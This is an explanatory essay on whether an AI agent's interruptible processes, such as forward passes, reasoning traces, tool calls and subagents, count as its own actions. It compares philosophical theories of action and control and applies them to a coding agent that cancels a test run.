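# Whether an AI agent's internal processes count as its own actions when they can be interrupted

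## What can be interrupted in an AI agent, and by whom

An AI agent is a computer system that works through a task in many steps, with a language model choosing the steps and ordinary software carrying them out. A coding agent, for example, reads a program's files, edits them, runs the tests and edits again. An agent may have several processes running at once: calculation within the model, reasoning the model writes out for itself, commands running on a machine, and sometimes other agents it has started. The agent can halt some of these partway, its user can halt others, and a few run to the end once started.

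Engineers say that an agent ran the tests, but few would as readily say that it multiplied the matrices in its fourteenth layer, even though the multiplication happened inside the model and the tests may have run on another server. Philosophers use "action" to mean something an agent does, as opposed to something that merely happens in it or to it. One way to draw this line is to count a process as the agent's own action if the agent could have stopped it but let it run. Whether this is right depends partly on what an agent can stop, which is an engineering question, and partly on what makes anything an action, which philosophers were debating long before language models existed.

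### The problem of action

In 1978 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described the problem of action as explaining "the contrast between what an agent does and what merely happens to him". The verb "do" is too broad to mark this contrast. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person who coughs, blushes or thrashes in a seizure has done something in a minimal sense, but is usually passive.

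Bianchi (2025), in *On Action and Integration*, finds two contrasts in Frankfurt's statement. The first is between the whole human being and the activity of the parts. Bone marrow making blood cells and neurons firing are things that happen in a person. The second is between causing a change and undergoing one. A burn from a drop of acid and a shove from behind are things that happen to a person. Following the philosopher John Hyman, Bianchi says that we are inactive with respect to the marrow and passive with respect to the acid. Inactivity is the absence of activity, whereas passivity is its converse, being acted on by something else. Frankfurt's own solution was guidance, the kind of control a person has in being ready and able to adjust a movement as it unfolds. Bianchi instead relies on the executive system, the psychological functions that allocate attention, hold goals in mind, and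 inhibit or switch tasks.

Both contrasts also apply to machines. A multiplication inside a model's layers is a good candidate for something that merely happens in an agent. A user who presses a key and freezes the agent mid-sentence has done something to it. Interruption makes the two contrasts easy to confuse. When a user stops an agent's command, the stopping happens to the agent, whether or not the command was the agent's own action. Concluding that the agent was passive all along because the user stopped it confuses the two.

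### From the forward pass to the subagent

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how. The model maps each token of its input to a list of numbers, and each layer of the network updates those lists using information from the other tokens. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens before it. One run through the layers is called a forward pass.

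An ordinary model cannot stop its own forward pass. Every input goes through all of a fixed stack of layers, and no component of the model produces an output that could end the pass early. Someone with access to the server can shut the model down, but the model would not be exercising self-control.

Looped language models are an exception. They send each token through the same block of layers several times, and some have a halting head, a small extra layer that estimates after each round whether the token may stop. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) give the formula in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* If λₜ is the probability that a token stops at round t, given that it has reached that round, then the probability of stopping exactly there is pₜ = λₜ(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₜ₋₁), and any remaining probability goes to the last round. A separate exit rule uses these probabilities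 to decide when to stop, usually at the first round where the running total p₁ + … + pₜ reaches a threshold such as 90%.

Tokens can run for many more rounds than the head predicts. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token whose average stopping point is 3.7 rounds out of eight. It runs all eight because 18% of its probability sits on the final round, so the total reaches 90% only there. In one of their trained 370-million-parameter models, the head predicted 3.74 rounds on average, but tokens ran 7.76. A different training method, with a much laxer threshold, reduced the actual average to 2.83. Batches of 32 texts still ran 4.40 rounds on average, because a batch continues until its slowest token finishes.

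Ouro, a looped model that its developers have released, works similarly. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes a threshold that developers can set once for all inputs or tune for each task, and a training stage that adjusts the exit gate while the rest of the model stays frozen. Even in these designs, the model interrupts itself only in a rather weak sense, because it produces an estimate of when to stop and a rule that somebody else wrote acts on that estimate.

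With an ordinary model, the first practical chance to interrupt comes between tokens. Software picks one token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Between these runs, a user or a length limit can stop the output. The model can also stop writing by making the token that ends its turn likely. It can add tokens but cannot remove any already in the text.

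Interruption matters most in the reasoning trace, the text a model writes to itself before it answers or acts. Every new token comes from a fresh pass over everything written so far, so the model can abandon an argument halfway, write that the approach was wrong, and try another. Traces let models solve, in many steps, problems that no single forward pass could solve. But Millière and Buckner report evidence that the logical validity of a trace can have little to do with whether the final answer is correct. If so, breaking off a line of written reasoning may not affect the computation that determines the answer.

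A tool call moves the process outside the model. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a command to run the tests. The harness, which is the software around the model, reads the request, runs the command, adds the output to the model's text and gives the model its next turn. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses "harness" in this sense for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. While the harness waits, the model runs no forward passes for that conversation, so it cannot reconsider the request. It can cancel a call only if the harness gives it another turn before the call ends.

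In Claude Code, the model can start a command in the background and carry on working, or the harness can move a slow command there. According to Anthropic, a foreground command gets two minutes by default, and when the time runs out Claude Code ordinarily lets it continue in the background instead of killing it. The model can then stop it with the TaskStop tool, which Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists alongside the tools for reading and editing files.

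According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, the user can press Escape to stop a response or a tool call partway and keep the work done so far. If the user instead types a correction while tool calls are running, the calls continue and the model reads the message only once they finish.

An agent can start other agents, called subagents, to do part of its task. In Claude Code, subagents run in the background by default, and each works from its own text. The parent agent can stop one with the same TaskStop tool, but Anthropic notes that the parent sees only the subagent's final result, so it has little basis for deciding when to stop one. The user can stop all background subagents in the session with a separate key command. A background subagent can also stop background tasks, but Anthropic gives no subagent the tool that ends the main conversation. The main agent has that tool for two rare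 cases: persistent abuse after a warning, and a user's confirmed request to end the session.

Self-interruption occurs when an agent halts or redirects a process of its own that is under way, and outside interruption occurs when a user, an overseer or another system does so. This distinction depends on where the agent ends. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls the usual design "Cartesian agency", in which a learned model is separate from an engineered runtime and exchanges only text and structured requests with it. The rules for stopping, retrying and granting permission are in the runtime, and the model receives them only if the runtime writes them into its text. In a brain, by contrast, the circuits that predict are not functionally separate from those that move the muscles.

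When a command hits its time limit, the agent has stopped itself if its harness counts as part of it, but has been interrupted from outside if the agent is the model alone. In unattended sessions, Claude Code lets the model set how long a background command may run, up to two hours by default, and kills the command when the time is up. Because the model chose the limit, this looks more like self-interruption arranged in advance, even though the model may be busy with something else when the command is killed.

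### A coding agent cancels its tests

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a shop's tax calculation. The agent edits the code and starts the full test suite in the background, which takes about forty minutes. It also starts a subagent to look for the same bug elsewhere in the program. When the agent reads the first lines of test output, it notices that it has pointed the tests at a database the whole team uses, so it cancels the run. While it is reasoning about how to restart the tests safely, the programmer, who has seen the same output, presses the interrupt key, and the agent stops mid-sentence. The subagent keeps searching because the programmer has not used the separate command that halts subagents.

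| Process | Who can halt it, and when | What becomes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Each forward pass | Nobody within the agent | Runs to its end |
| Each sampled token | Nobody, once it is in the text; the model or the user can stop before the next one | Stays in the text |
| Reasoning about the restart | The model, between tokens; the user, at any time | The user halts it |
| Test run | The model, whenever it has a turn; the user, at any time; in some sessions the harness, at a time limit | The agent cancels it |
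| Subagent's search | The main agent, through the harness; the user, by a separate command | Still running |

Cancelling the tests was itself a tool call. The model wrote the request token by token, and each token came from a forward pass it could not stop. The agent can therefore interrupt the tests only through smaller processes that it cannot interrupt, much as a person's decision to stop walking depends on neurons whose firing the person does not control. Anyone who uses interruptibility to decide what counts as an action has to say which level of process the criterion applies to.

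### Three questions about one process

Someone who asks whether the test run was "really the agent's" may be asking several questions at once. One is whether the run was an action at all or just something that happened. Another is who performed the action, which could be the model, the harness, the subagent, the programmer or the company that built the system. The person may also be asking whether whoever did it acted intentionally or deserves blame for it.

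How much the questions differ depends on the theory of action. In the broadest sense of the word, anything that brings about a change acts. Hyman holds a view of this kind, and Bianchi illustrates it with cyanide, which is an agent because it has the power to poison. By that standard a forward pass is trivially an action, and the only dispute is whose action it is. Narrower accounts begin with intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* sets out the standard view, from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, that an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. If someone turns on a light and alerts a burglar without meaning to, alerting the burglar is still their action, because turning on the light was intentional.

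Suppose the tests had wiped a colleague's records from the shared database before the agent cancelled the run. Cancelling does not restore the records, and neither does Claude Code's undo function, which covers changes to files but not to databases. On the standard view, if the agent started the tests intentionally, then it deleted the records, though unintentionally. Stopping the run later does not change this, but it may well affect how much people blame the agent.

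Whether language models have beliefs and desires is disputed, and the positions Millière and Buckner survey range from calling the idea a category error to taking it literally. Treating action as a separate question lets us discuss it before that dispute is settled, and there are also independent reasons to separate the two. Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that philosophers who start from intentional human action find it difficult to give a positive account of simpler kinds. People duck a blow or shift their weight to keep their balance without intending to, and Hyman counts these as things they do.

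A coding agent might also be an agent only in name. The philosopher Patrick Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs for their usefulness in reaching a goal over several steps, and Millière and Buckner think that many systems built on language models arguably meet this condition. In 2024, Leonard Dung treated agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions. He rated language models low on autonomy because they needed prompting, and low on efficacy because they could not directly act on the physical world. A system that starts other agents and cancels its own commands is harder to rate low on autonomy, even if a person set the task.

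The answers matter for responsibility, because the programmer's colleague will want to know who deleted the records. "The agent did it" attributes the deletion to the agent, while "it happened while the agent was running" does not. The answers also matter on any view that ties moral status, the standing of a being whose interests count for their own sake, to the capacity to act. On such a view, a system has a stronger claim to moral consideration if the evidence suggests that its processes are its own actions rather than things that merely happen in it.

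## Accounts that define action by control or by the power to stop

Donald Davidson's causal theory, long the orthodox account of action, gives no role to the power to stop. On this theory, an event is an action when the agent's reasons caused it. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) explains that a reason, for Davidson, combines an attitude in favour of something, such as wanting the room lit, with a belief that a particular act would bring it about. Someone flips a switch intentionally if the flipping was caused by their wish for light and their belief that flipping the switch will light the room. A reason makes an act intentional only under a description that fits the belief. If the person's belief was only about "turning on the light" and not about the switch, they turned on the light intentionally, but this reason does not make the act intentional as a flipping of the switch.

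Davidson himself saw a gap in this account. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be free of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would free him. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. His want and belief caused the same movement he would have made to free himself, yet he did not let go intentionally, and it seems odd to say that he acted at all. Philosophers call such a route from reason to movement a deviant causal chain. In another standard case, a man shoots at an enemy and misses, but the shot wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death.

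The same gap could arise with a coding agent. Suppose it decides to end a test run, then reasons about the decision for so long that the harness kills the run at its time limit. The decision caused the run to end, but the agent did not end it.

Some of Davidson's successors tried to solve this problem by making the intention more detailed. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser require the agent to follow a plan that the intention contains. The gunman planned to kill with a bullet to the chest, so death by pigs does not count. Di Nucci replies that a new accident can defeat each new detail. The bullet might hit the chest, fail to pierce a protective vest, and knock the victim onto a knife. Even a plan that fixes the bullet's whole path is not enough, because an invisible superhero might catch a stray bullet and steer it along that path. The death would then match the plan, but the gunman would not have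 killed anyone. Di Nucci argues that these cases lack control, which no amount of detail in the intention can supply.

### Readiness to intervene

On Frankfurt's account, a movement is an action when the person guides it while it is happening, regardless of its history. Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when some mechanism is ready to compensate for anything that would push it off course. Purposive behaviour is not always action, because the mechanism may not be the person's. In an example Carter takes from Frankfurt, the pupils of the eye widen when the light fades, but the person does not guide them.

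Frankfurt gives the example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. Gravity alone moves the car, and the driver, satisfied with its speed and direction, never touches the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt holds that the car is still moving under the driver's guidance, because the driver is prepared to intervene if something threatens the drive and is in a position to do so more or less effectively.

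Di Nucci thinks unexercised control suffices because an account of action in terms of control would be circular if controlling were itself an action. The account therefore needs a form of control that a person can have without actively using it. On this view, a movement can be an action even if no belief or intention about that particular movement caused it. Di Nucci does not deny that actions have causes, or that causal mechanisms make guidance possible.

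Mele objects that the driver could hardly be satisfied with the car's speed without some desire or intention about it, and that this desire or intention is a natural candidate for the cause of the coasting. Di Nucci answers that Mele has shown only that the driver may have such an intention, whereas the causal theory requires that the driver does have it. Perhaps the driver intends only to get home, and lets the car coast because that is compatible with getting home, without intending to coast. Having no intention to stop coasting is different from intending to coast, and only the intention is a mental state that could cause anything. Di Nucci also borrows an argument from Carolina Sartorio about a bystander who fails to jump in after a drowning child. Sartorio argues that the bystander fails to jump in because he didn't form an intention to jump, not because he intended to stay out of the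 water. If coasting is an omission to steer, the lack of an intention may explain it in the same way.

The reply succeeds against Mele, but it relies on the driver's intention to get home. Without a goal like that, nothing would count as the drive going wrong, so the driver would have nothing to be ready to correct.

### The power to refrain

Steward (2021), in *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power*, argues that agency is a power its owner can either exercise or leave unexercised, so a genuine action must be something the agent was able not to do. A voter meets this condition if they were able not to perform this particular act of voting, even if a watching manipulator might have prevented them from voting for the other candidate.

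In *Responses*, an earlier reply to critics, Steward (2013) calls this a refrainment power and adds that the agent needs it only under some description of the act. For example, a dancer who could not stop moving might still be able to stop flexing a foot.

The approach works well for idle movements. People tap along to music, fiddle with their jewellery or rub their chins without intending to, and sometimes without realising it. A theory built on intentions has trouble with these movements. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Steward counted them as things people do, because a person can immediately bring them under deliberate control. A Parkinsonian tremor in the hand is different, since the person cannot simply stop it.

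*Agentially Controlled Action* quotes Yair Levy's strict version of the idea, that a person is performing an action at a given time if and only if the person then has the capacity and the opportunity to stop the movements intentionally and to continue them. Of these accounts, Levy's comes closest to treating interruptibility as what makes something an action. It differs from Frankfurt's because a person may be able to end a process without being able to keep it on course. For example, a train passenger within reach of the emergency brake can end the journey without driving the train.

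### Aim, support and explanation

Kelley's *A Control Theory of Action* also defines action as movement that the mover controls, but divides control into three conditions. The theory concerns action that succeeds by the agent's own standards. Acid corrodes metal, but it does not succeed at anything, because it sets no standard for itself.

Under the aim condition, the agent must aim at the movement while making it, which means representing it in a positive way or as something to be brought about. The representation can be unconscious and need not involve language. Many animals therefore have aims. A pianist can aim at the exact motion of one finger through a motor representation that serves the intention to play the sonata. The aim must belong to the agent and not just to a subsystem, but Kelley leaves the question of what makes an aim belong to the agent for further work.

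The modal condition excludes luck by requiring that the movement would still have matched the aim if things had been slightly different. Kelley points out that differences in circumstances and differences in the aim both matter. One basketball player can make a free throw when the air is colder, when she is more tired, or when the court is outdoors, so her success is circumstantially robust. Another can score in whatever way she chooses, straight through the hoop, off the backboard or off the front rim, but only under very precise conditions. Her success is content sensitive, because her throw changes to match her aim. Both players have considerable control over their throws, and neither succeeds by luck.

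Digestion shows why Kelley also needs an explanatory condition. The body digests food reliably under many conditions. Someone who feels a gurgle and forms the aim of digesting will reliably achieve that aim, but the aim has nothing to do with the success. So the aim must help explain why the movement reliably matches it. This condition is still not enough for control. A doctor might read a patient's mind, see an intention to kick, and tap the patient's knee to make the leg fly up. The intention helps explain the kick, but the doctor controls it. The patient would control it too only if they knew of the doctor's habit and used it as a means of kicking.

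Together the conditions give a definition. A movement *m* of an agent *x* is *x*'s action under a description φ just in case:

1. *x* aims at φ-ing during the φ-ing;
2. *m* is a φ-ing with enough modal support, meaning that enough of these "would still have matched" statements are true;
3. the explanation of that supported success includes *x*'s aim, and otherwise lies mostly in *x*'s body or mind, or in outside things that *x* uses as means.

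Control defined this way comes in degrees and varieties. Kelley reads Davidson's theory as describing one variety, which rests on content sensitivity, and Frankfurt's as describing another, which rests on robustness and lacks an account of the aim. Even Davidson's climber has a little control, because his intention to drop his partner would have unnerved him in the same way in many similar situations. Whether the drop counts as an action depends on how much control one requires. Readers who find this too generous can restrict the third condition to "the right sort" of facts about the agent, but they would then have to say which facts those are, which brings back the problem of deviant causal chains.

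Kelley's verdicts on harder cases depend on where the aim comes from and what it explains. Digestion is not an action when the aim comes afterwards, but it may be one when a person eats in order to digest. Even then, the person controls digestion only under that very general description, not the stomach's individual contractions. Fidgeting is an action if subconscious aims explain it and those aims belong to the person, which Kelley treats as partly a question for psychology. A heating system may lack the required kind of representations, in which case people merely talk as if it had aims. If it does have aims, they may belong to whoever built it. Both doubts also apply to a coding agent, whose goal comes from a programmer's request and whose way of pursuing goals comes from training.

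### Acts that nobody can stop

A dart throw lasts less than a fifth of a second, too short for the player to feel an error in the arm's movement and correct it. The player also can't stop the dart after releasing it. A frog's tongue strike is similar, and Kelley contrasts this "point-and-shoot" behaviour with a leopard's attack, which the animal may guide from start to finish. In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow also distinguished purposeful behaviour that uses feedback from purposeful behaviour that does not.

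Ballistic acts like the dart throw are a serious problem for the claim that action requires the power to stop. Midway through the movement, the dart player is no more able to intervene than the climber whose hands are shaking. If that ability decided what counts as action, the two movements would fall into the same class. The obvious difference between them is how each began, which is what Davidson focused on.

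Steward could reply that the player was able not to throw. That seems right, but it is a power to refrain from starting, and a person can easily refrain from starting a process that would be impossible to interrupt. Levy cannot use this reply so easily, because Levy's condition requires the capacity to stop at the time of the movement.

Ballistic acts can also be highly skilled. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, holds that agents have control when their behaviour repeatedly and flexibly matches their plans. Shepherd mentions a rule of thumb that basketball players who hope to make 40 per cent of their three-point shots in games should make 80 out of 100 in practice. A player cannot correct a shot once the ball has left the hand, but making 80 out of 100 shows a great deal of control. A darts novice who hits the bullseye has much less. The novice could have hit the floor by aiming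 at it, but would probably miss the bullseye on a second attempt. Kelley counts the novice's hit as an action only in contexts where a low degree of control is enough.

An agent can also have the power to stop without the power to correct. *Ballistic Action* (2018) mentions Davidson's example of a person who intentionally makes ten legible carbon copies without knowing they are doing so. The writer can put down the pen at any time, but if they cannot tell that the tenth sheet is coming out blank, they cannot press harder to correct it.

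Computer agents perform ballistic acts too. When a coding agent sends an email through its harness, it may have no way to recall it, but it would be strange to say that the agent didn't send it. A forward pass is also ballistic, as is much of human thinking if Galen Strawson is right about "mental ballistics". Sending the email seems much more likely to count as an action than the forward pass does. Since the agent can stop neither, something other than the power to stop must explain the difference.

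### Breathing and the causal objection

The power to stop a process is also not enough to make that process an agent's own action. An agent with the right permissions could kill a backup job that a colleague had scheduled, but letting the job finish does not make the backup the agent's action. *Agentially Controlled Action* develops this kind of case into a general argument against what it calls mere capacity views, which locate control in what an agent could do to a movement rather than in what the agent does.

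Its main example is breathing. A respiratory centre in the brainstem sets the depth and rhythm of each breath, using signals from sensors that track the gases in the blood. People can also breathe deliberately, to calm down or to recover after a run, and then the motor cortex takes part. Deliberate breathing is an action, whereas ordinary breathing is a standard example of something that merely happens in the body. Yet a person can intervene in ordinary breathing at any time, and reliably does so when short of air, so it satisfies both Frankfurt's condition and Levy's.

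A defender of the capacity view could accept the result and count all breathing as action. People would then be acting throughout their waking lives, and perhaps in their sleep too, since a sleeper who has trouble breathing can wake and take deliberate breaths. The brainstem and spinal cord can also produce the ordinary breathing rhythm by themselves. On a capacity view, adding a higher control system that never did anything would turn those breaths into the person's actions, even though they were produced in the same way as before.

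Steward had already conceded in *Responses*, after Christos Douskos raised the point against the 2012 book, that being able to control a process is not enough to make it an action. On Steward's revised view, absent-minded tapping differs from a tremor because the person is already controlling the tapping. Similarly, someone fiddling with a necklace reaches for the necklace rather than for something at random, and controls the finger movements rather finely. Steward suggests that people mean such movements in a weaker sense than intending them, but admits to having no worked-out account of that sense.

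Another reply, which Di Nucci and Levy have each made, is that control over breathing or blinking is too limited to count, because nobody can suppress either indefinitely. *Agentially Controlled Action* answers that ordinary actions have limits too. No one can keep an arm raised forever, but raising an arm is still an action. And some automatic processes do not have this limit. People with a severe fear of swallowing avoid it for long stretches, and a determined person could presumably control their own posture all day.

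Requiring the person to be aware of the capacity to intervene does not help much. Explicit awareness is too strict a requirement, because a driver changing gear is rarely thinking about how to recover from a slip. If tacit awareness is enough, automatic breathing still counts as action, since people know tacitly that they can take a breath.

Other philosophers have tried to rebuild the non-causal approach or replace it. Baril (2020), in *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control*, bases control on a disposition to endorse what one is doing. This seems to include breathing, which most people would endorse if asked. Asma (2021), in *The Guidance Theory of Action*, finds existing guidance theories problematic and returns to Anscombe, on the ground that actions and mere movements differ in their nature.

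*Agentially Controlled Action* proposes that agents control a movement only by causally influencing it, even slightly, as it unfolds. Wayne Wu argues that acting always involves attention, which selects one way of continuing from the many available, and Chandra Sripada describes control as a series of decisions, each lasting a few hundred milliseconds. On this view, Frankfurt's driver was active throughout, watching the road, judging the speed and repeatedly deciding to leave the wheel alone. A driver who shut their eyes, or became absorbed in thinking about an argument from work, would no longer be in control of the coasting car.

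The verdict on the absorbed driver is debatable. People often drive a familiar route with their minds elsewhere, and few would say they had not been driving. A defender of the theory could point to small corrections at the wheel, but a coasting car may need none. Still, breathing shows that readiness to intervene is not sufficient for action, and Steward's concession suggests that this point can persuade even someone who began with the opposite view.

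The contrast between causal and counterfactual accounts is less sharp than it appears in the debate. Kelley considers the objection that only what actually happens should matter to whether something is an action, and replies that what happens and what would have happened are hard to separate. Many philosophers analyse causation in terms of what would have followed if the cause had been absent. Ordinary breathing lacks the right counterfactual, because it would have gone on in the same way if the person had never thought about it.

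### Goals that make the difference

Christian List builds a definition of control on a counterfactual of that kind and applies it to machines. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and has causal control over its actions. Causal control means that the system's goals, beliefs and similar states are the difference-making causes of what it does. For a person's mental state to be such a cause of an action, two statements must be true:

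- If the person did not have that state, they would not perform the action.
- If the person had that state in other similar circumstances, they would also perform the action.

A committee member's intention to vote yes, rather than the exact pattern of neurons firing, makes the difference to whether their arm goes up, because many other patterns would also have raised it. List's test excludes digestion and reflexes because nobody explains them by citing an intention.

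For an AI system, the issue is whether its goals and representations ever explain its behaviour better than a description of its algorithm does. List does not attribute choice to a thermostat or a simple chess computer, since a mechanical explanation of either is at least as good and arguably simpler. In practice, it may be impossible to explain a more complex system's behaviour without mentioning its goals. It does not matter that many systems act only when prompted. List compares such a system between tasks to a hibernating animal, whose agency is temporarily dormant.

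This definition of control does not include the power to stop. If the dart player's intention made the difference to the throw, the player controlled it, however short it was. List treats the ability to do otherwise separately, under alternative possibilities. Davidson's climber is a problem for the definition. He would not have loosened his grip without his murderous thought, and in similar circumstances the thought might well have unnerved him again, so the slip appears to satisfy both statements. List accepts that the account needs more detail, and the climber's case is one reason it does.

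### Verdicts on the cancelled test run

The coding agent described earlier cancelled its tests because they were using the team's database. The accounts disagree about how much of that run was the agent's action. The table compares them on the assumption that the agent has the kinds of goals and beliefs each theory needs, and it extends Levy's condition, which concerns bodily movements, to tool calls.

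| Account | Was the test run the agent's action? | Does the power to cancel matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal theory (Davidson) | Yes, if its reasons caused the run in the right way | No |
| Guidance (Frankfurt) | Yes, as part of fixing the bug; doubtful for the run taken alone | Yes, as a way to keep the larger task on course |
| Stopping and continuing (Levy) | Yes, but only at times when the agent can act on the run | Yes, it is half of the test |
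| Refraining, with actual control (Steward's revised view) | Yes, if the agent could have held back and was in fact controlling the run | Yes, but it is not enough |
| Aim, modal support and explanation (Kelley) | The request was; the work on the server was a process that the agent controlled | Not required, though it can add to the degree of control |
| Ongoing causal control | The launch, the checking and the cancelling were; unattended stretches were not | Only when the agent uses it or is deciding whether to |
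| Difference-making goals (List) | Yes, if the aim of checking the repair made the difference | No |

The agent may not have guided the test run, because it could cancel the run but not repair it. But cancelling did correct the course of the larger job, which was to fix the bug without damaging anyone's data, and a supporter of Frankfurt could reasonably say that the agent was guiding that job throughout.

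Kelley's split verdict comes from the view that an agent's actions are changes in the agent itself, even when people describe them by their distant effects, such as building a house. If the server is not part of the agent, the agent's action was to issue the request, which people may truthfully describe as starting the tests. The agent used the harness and the server as means. Issuing the request was not an action under the description "using the team's database", because the agent neither aimed at that nor foresaw it.

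Steward argues that the power to settle what happens is incompatible with determinism, so a program whose every step followed from the one before would never act. Sampling tokens at random removes strict determinism, but it is far from clear that a random draw gives the agent the power to refrain. List disagrees with Steward, arguing that a system can be deterministic at the level of its circuits and still have several options open at the level at which we describe its choices, and that only the second level matters.

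List's account has the practical advantage of being testable. Researchers could give the agent a different goal, keep everything else the same, and see whether it still started the tests. If the harness started the tests automatically after every edit, they would run regardless of the agent's goal, and the run would not be the agent's action. The agent could still cancel that run as easily as one it had chosen to start, and the programmer could cancel it too, which is a good reason not to treat the power to cancel a run as proof that it is one's own action.

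### Acts halted halfway

In ordinary language, the agent was running the test suite even though it never finished. Similarly, a woman who steps off the kerb, sees a bus and turns back was crossing the road, although she never crossed it. Linguists call this the imperfective paradox. It does not arise for verbs without a built-in end point, such as "walk", because if she was walking, then she walked.

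Kelley's treatment of failed action gives a similar result. When a player misses a free throw, no event fits the description "making a free throw", but one does fit "attempting a free throw", and it was the player's action under that description. Similarly, the woman's steps into the road were her action under the description "trying to cross" or "walking towards the other side". This is true whether she stopped herself or a friend pulled her back, even though the pull was something that happened to her.

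So an act halted halfway is still an act if it was one before the halt. The coding agent was running the test suite when it was halted, and it had run some of the tests but not the whole suite.

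## Whether inner processes belong to the whole agent or to its parts

Kelley leaves open what makes an aim the agent's own and not just a subsystem's. This is especially hard to settle for processes inside the mind. When someone looks at a ball, their visual system binds its colour and shape into the appearance of a single object. Peacocke's *Mental Action* classifies this binding as mental activity, not mental action, because it takes place in a part of the mind. People do not control the binding, are not responsible for it and may be unaware of it. A mental action is something a person does as a whole, such as adding 67 and 78.

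An AI agent's forward passes resemble the binding more than the sum. Its written reasoning and its subagents are harder to classify, as is much of human thought.

### Mental ballistics

Galen Strawson (2003) argued in *Mental ballistics* that people do far less of their thinking than they suppose. On his account, a person sets their mind to a problem and then waits for thoughts to arrive. Someone who wants to picture a pink elephant starts from a description, and the imagination supplies the image. Strawson compares calling this imagining an action to calling a thrown dart's entry into the board an action. In deliberation too, he argues, reasons for and against come to mind automatically, and sometimes the person cannot stop them.

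Strawson still counts some mental activity as action, and Wayne Wu's *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity* collects his examples. A person can set their mind to a problem, perhaps by silently repeating key words, going over an inference or refreshing the image of a scene. They can also bring a wandering mind back to its subject, clear the mind to make it receptive, or stop thoughts that come quickly and take them up again. Strawson regards all of this as preparation that helps thoughts to come, not as the thinking itself.

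Strawson counts stopping a train of thought as an action, but not the train of thought itself. If he is right, a coding agent that abandons a line of reasoning acts only in breaking it off. Seli (2017) notes in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* that Strawson still considers our thoughts our own, even though they do not come directly from consciousness. On this view, a thought can be a person's own without being something the person did.

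### Control over some features of an act

Wu argues that Strawson's reasoning would abolish action altogether. It depends on a link between "automatic" and "uncontrolled" that comes from psychology. In 1977 Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin defined an automatic process as one that runs without the person's active control or attention. Later psychologists gave up the link, because many processes that seemed automatic turned out to depend on attention. Wu thinks Strawson still relies on it, and sets out three claims that cause trouble together:

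1. Automatic processes pervade human activity.
2. To act is to exert control.
3. If a process is automatic, the agent does not control it.

These claims imply that even Strawson's exceptions are not actions. Setting one's mind to a problem consists of imagining words and rehearsing inferences, which are the kinds of process Strawson called ballistic. The claims also seem to rule out bodily action. When someone reaches for a glass, the hand's path and speed, the force of the grip and the angle of each joint are all automatic, so the person seems to have nothing left to control. Even the intention to reach seems to be outside the person's control, because intentions come from deliberation, which Strawson also classed as ballistic. Since people plainly do act, either the claims are wrong or we are misreading them.

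The obvious solution is to drop the third claim, as the psychologists did. Wu keeps it but applies "controlled" and "automatic" to features of an act rather than to the whole act.

This proposal rests on what Wu calls the Many-Many Problem. A mathematics student in an exam has a huge number of propositions in memory and could do many things with each. She could use an axiom of set theory in a proof, think about how to format it for a journal, or put it into a jingle. To do anything, she has to take one path from a memory to a use, and her intention to solve the exam problem gives the relevant path priority. For Wu, a person controls an act as an act of a certain type if it carries out such a selection given their intention to do something of that type. The act is automatic under every other type, and the person is passive only if what happens is automatic under every type.

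A pianist who has practised a left-hand arpeggio until it needs no attention controls the playing of the piece, but the fingering is automatic. Someone who sets out to picture a pink elephant controls picturing one, but not which way it faces. Wu adds that the selections within an act are not further acts. For example, contracting certain hand muscles is part of tying one's shoelaces, not a further act one performs in order to tie them.

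Wu partly agrees with Strawson. A person can intend to find out whether a claim is true, but perhaps cannot intend to judge that it is true, so the judgement may be only the automatic end of an action. Intentions themselves may also arise automatically. Wu thinks this affects whether an act is free or rational, but not whether it is an act.

The reply shows that a process can have many automatic features and still be an action. But on this account control requires an intention, so someone who ducks a blow without intending to counts as passive, although we would normally say that ducking was something they did.

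Seli argues that Strawson sets too strict a standard for control. When Strawson says that we lack "intentional control" over the results of thinking, he probably means that we bring them about only by doing something else, as people get fitter by exercising. He is less likely to mean that we don't know the results in advance, because someone who already knew what 288 divided by 12 was would not need to work it out. Seli replies that raising an arm also depends on a neuromuscular process that runs by itself once it has begun. Even the will to think about something has causes in a person's beliefs and desires. Seli would therefore count the results of directed thinking as non-basic actions, which are things people do by doing something else.

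Turning on a washing machine is causally sufficient for the exact way the clothes tumble, but the person who turns it on doesn't control how each garment moves. Seli therefore goes too far in treating this as a model of how the will controls a thought. Wu's distinction handles the case better, since the person controls the washing of the clothes and the tumbling is automatic.

Strawson also appeals to experience, reporting that thinking feels like waiting for content to arrive. Seli suspects that Strawson's theory may produce this feeling. In a 2014 experiment that Seli describes, people who had read essays against free will showed less intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. The experiment used physical actions, so it makes Seli's explanation possible but doesn't show that it is true of Strawson.

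### Whether a wandering mind is active

Mind-wandering seems to be the clearest case of thinking that nobody directs. In *Why is Mind Wandering Interesting for Philosophers?* (2017), Metzinger describes it as a loss of mental autonomy that results in involuntary mental behaviour. In *Drifting and Directed Minds* (2021), Irving argues that it lacks attentional guidance. On this account, people guide their attention when they would feel pulled back from a distraction, whereas a wandering mind drifts from topic to topic unchecked. Like Frankfurt's idea of guidance, the account depends on what would happen if the thinker strayed. *Attention and Voluntariness in the Wandering Mind* offers counterexamples to Irving's account and proposes an alternative based on voluntariness.

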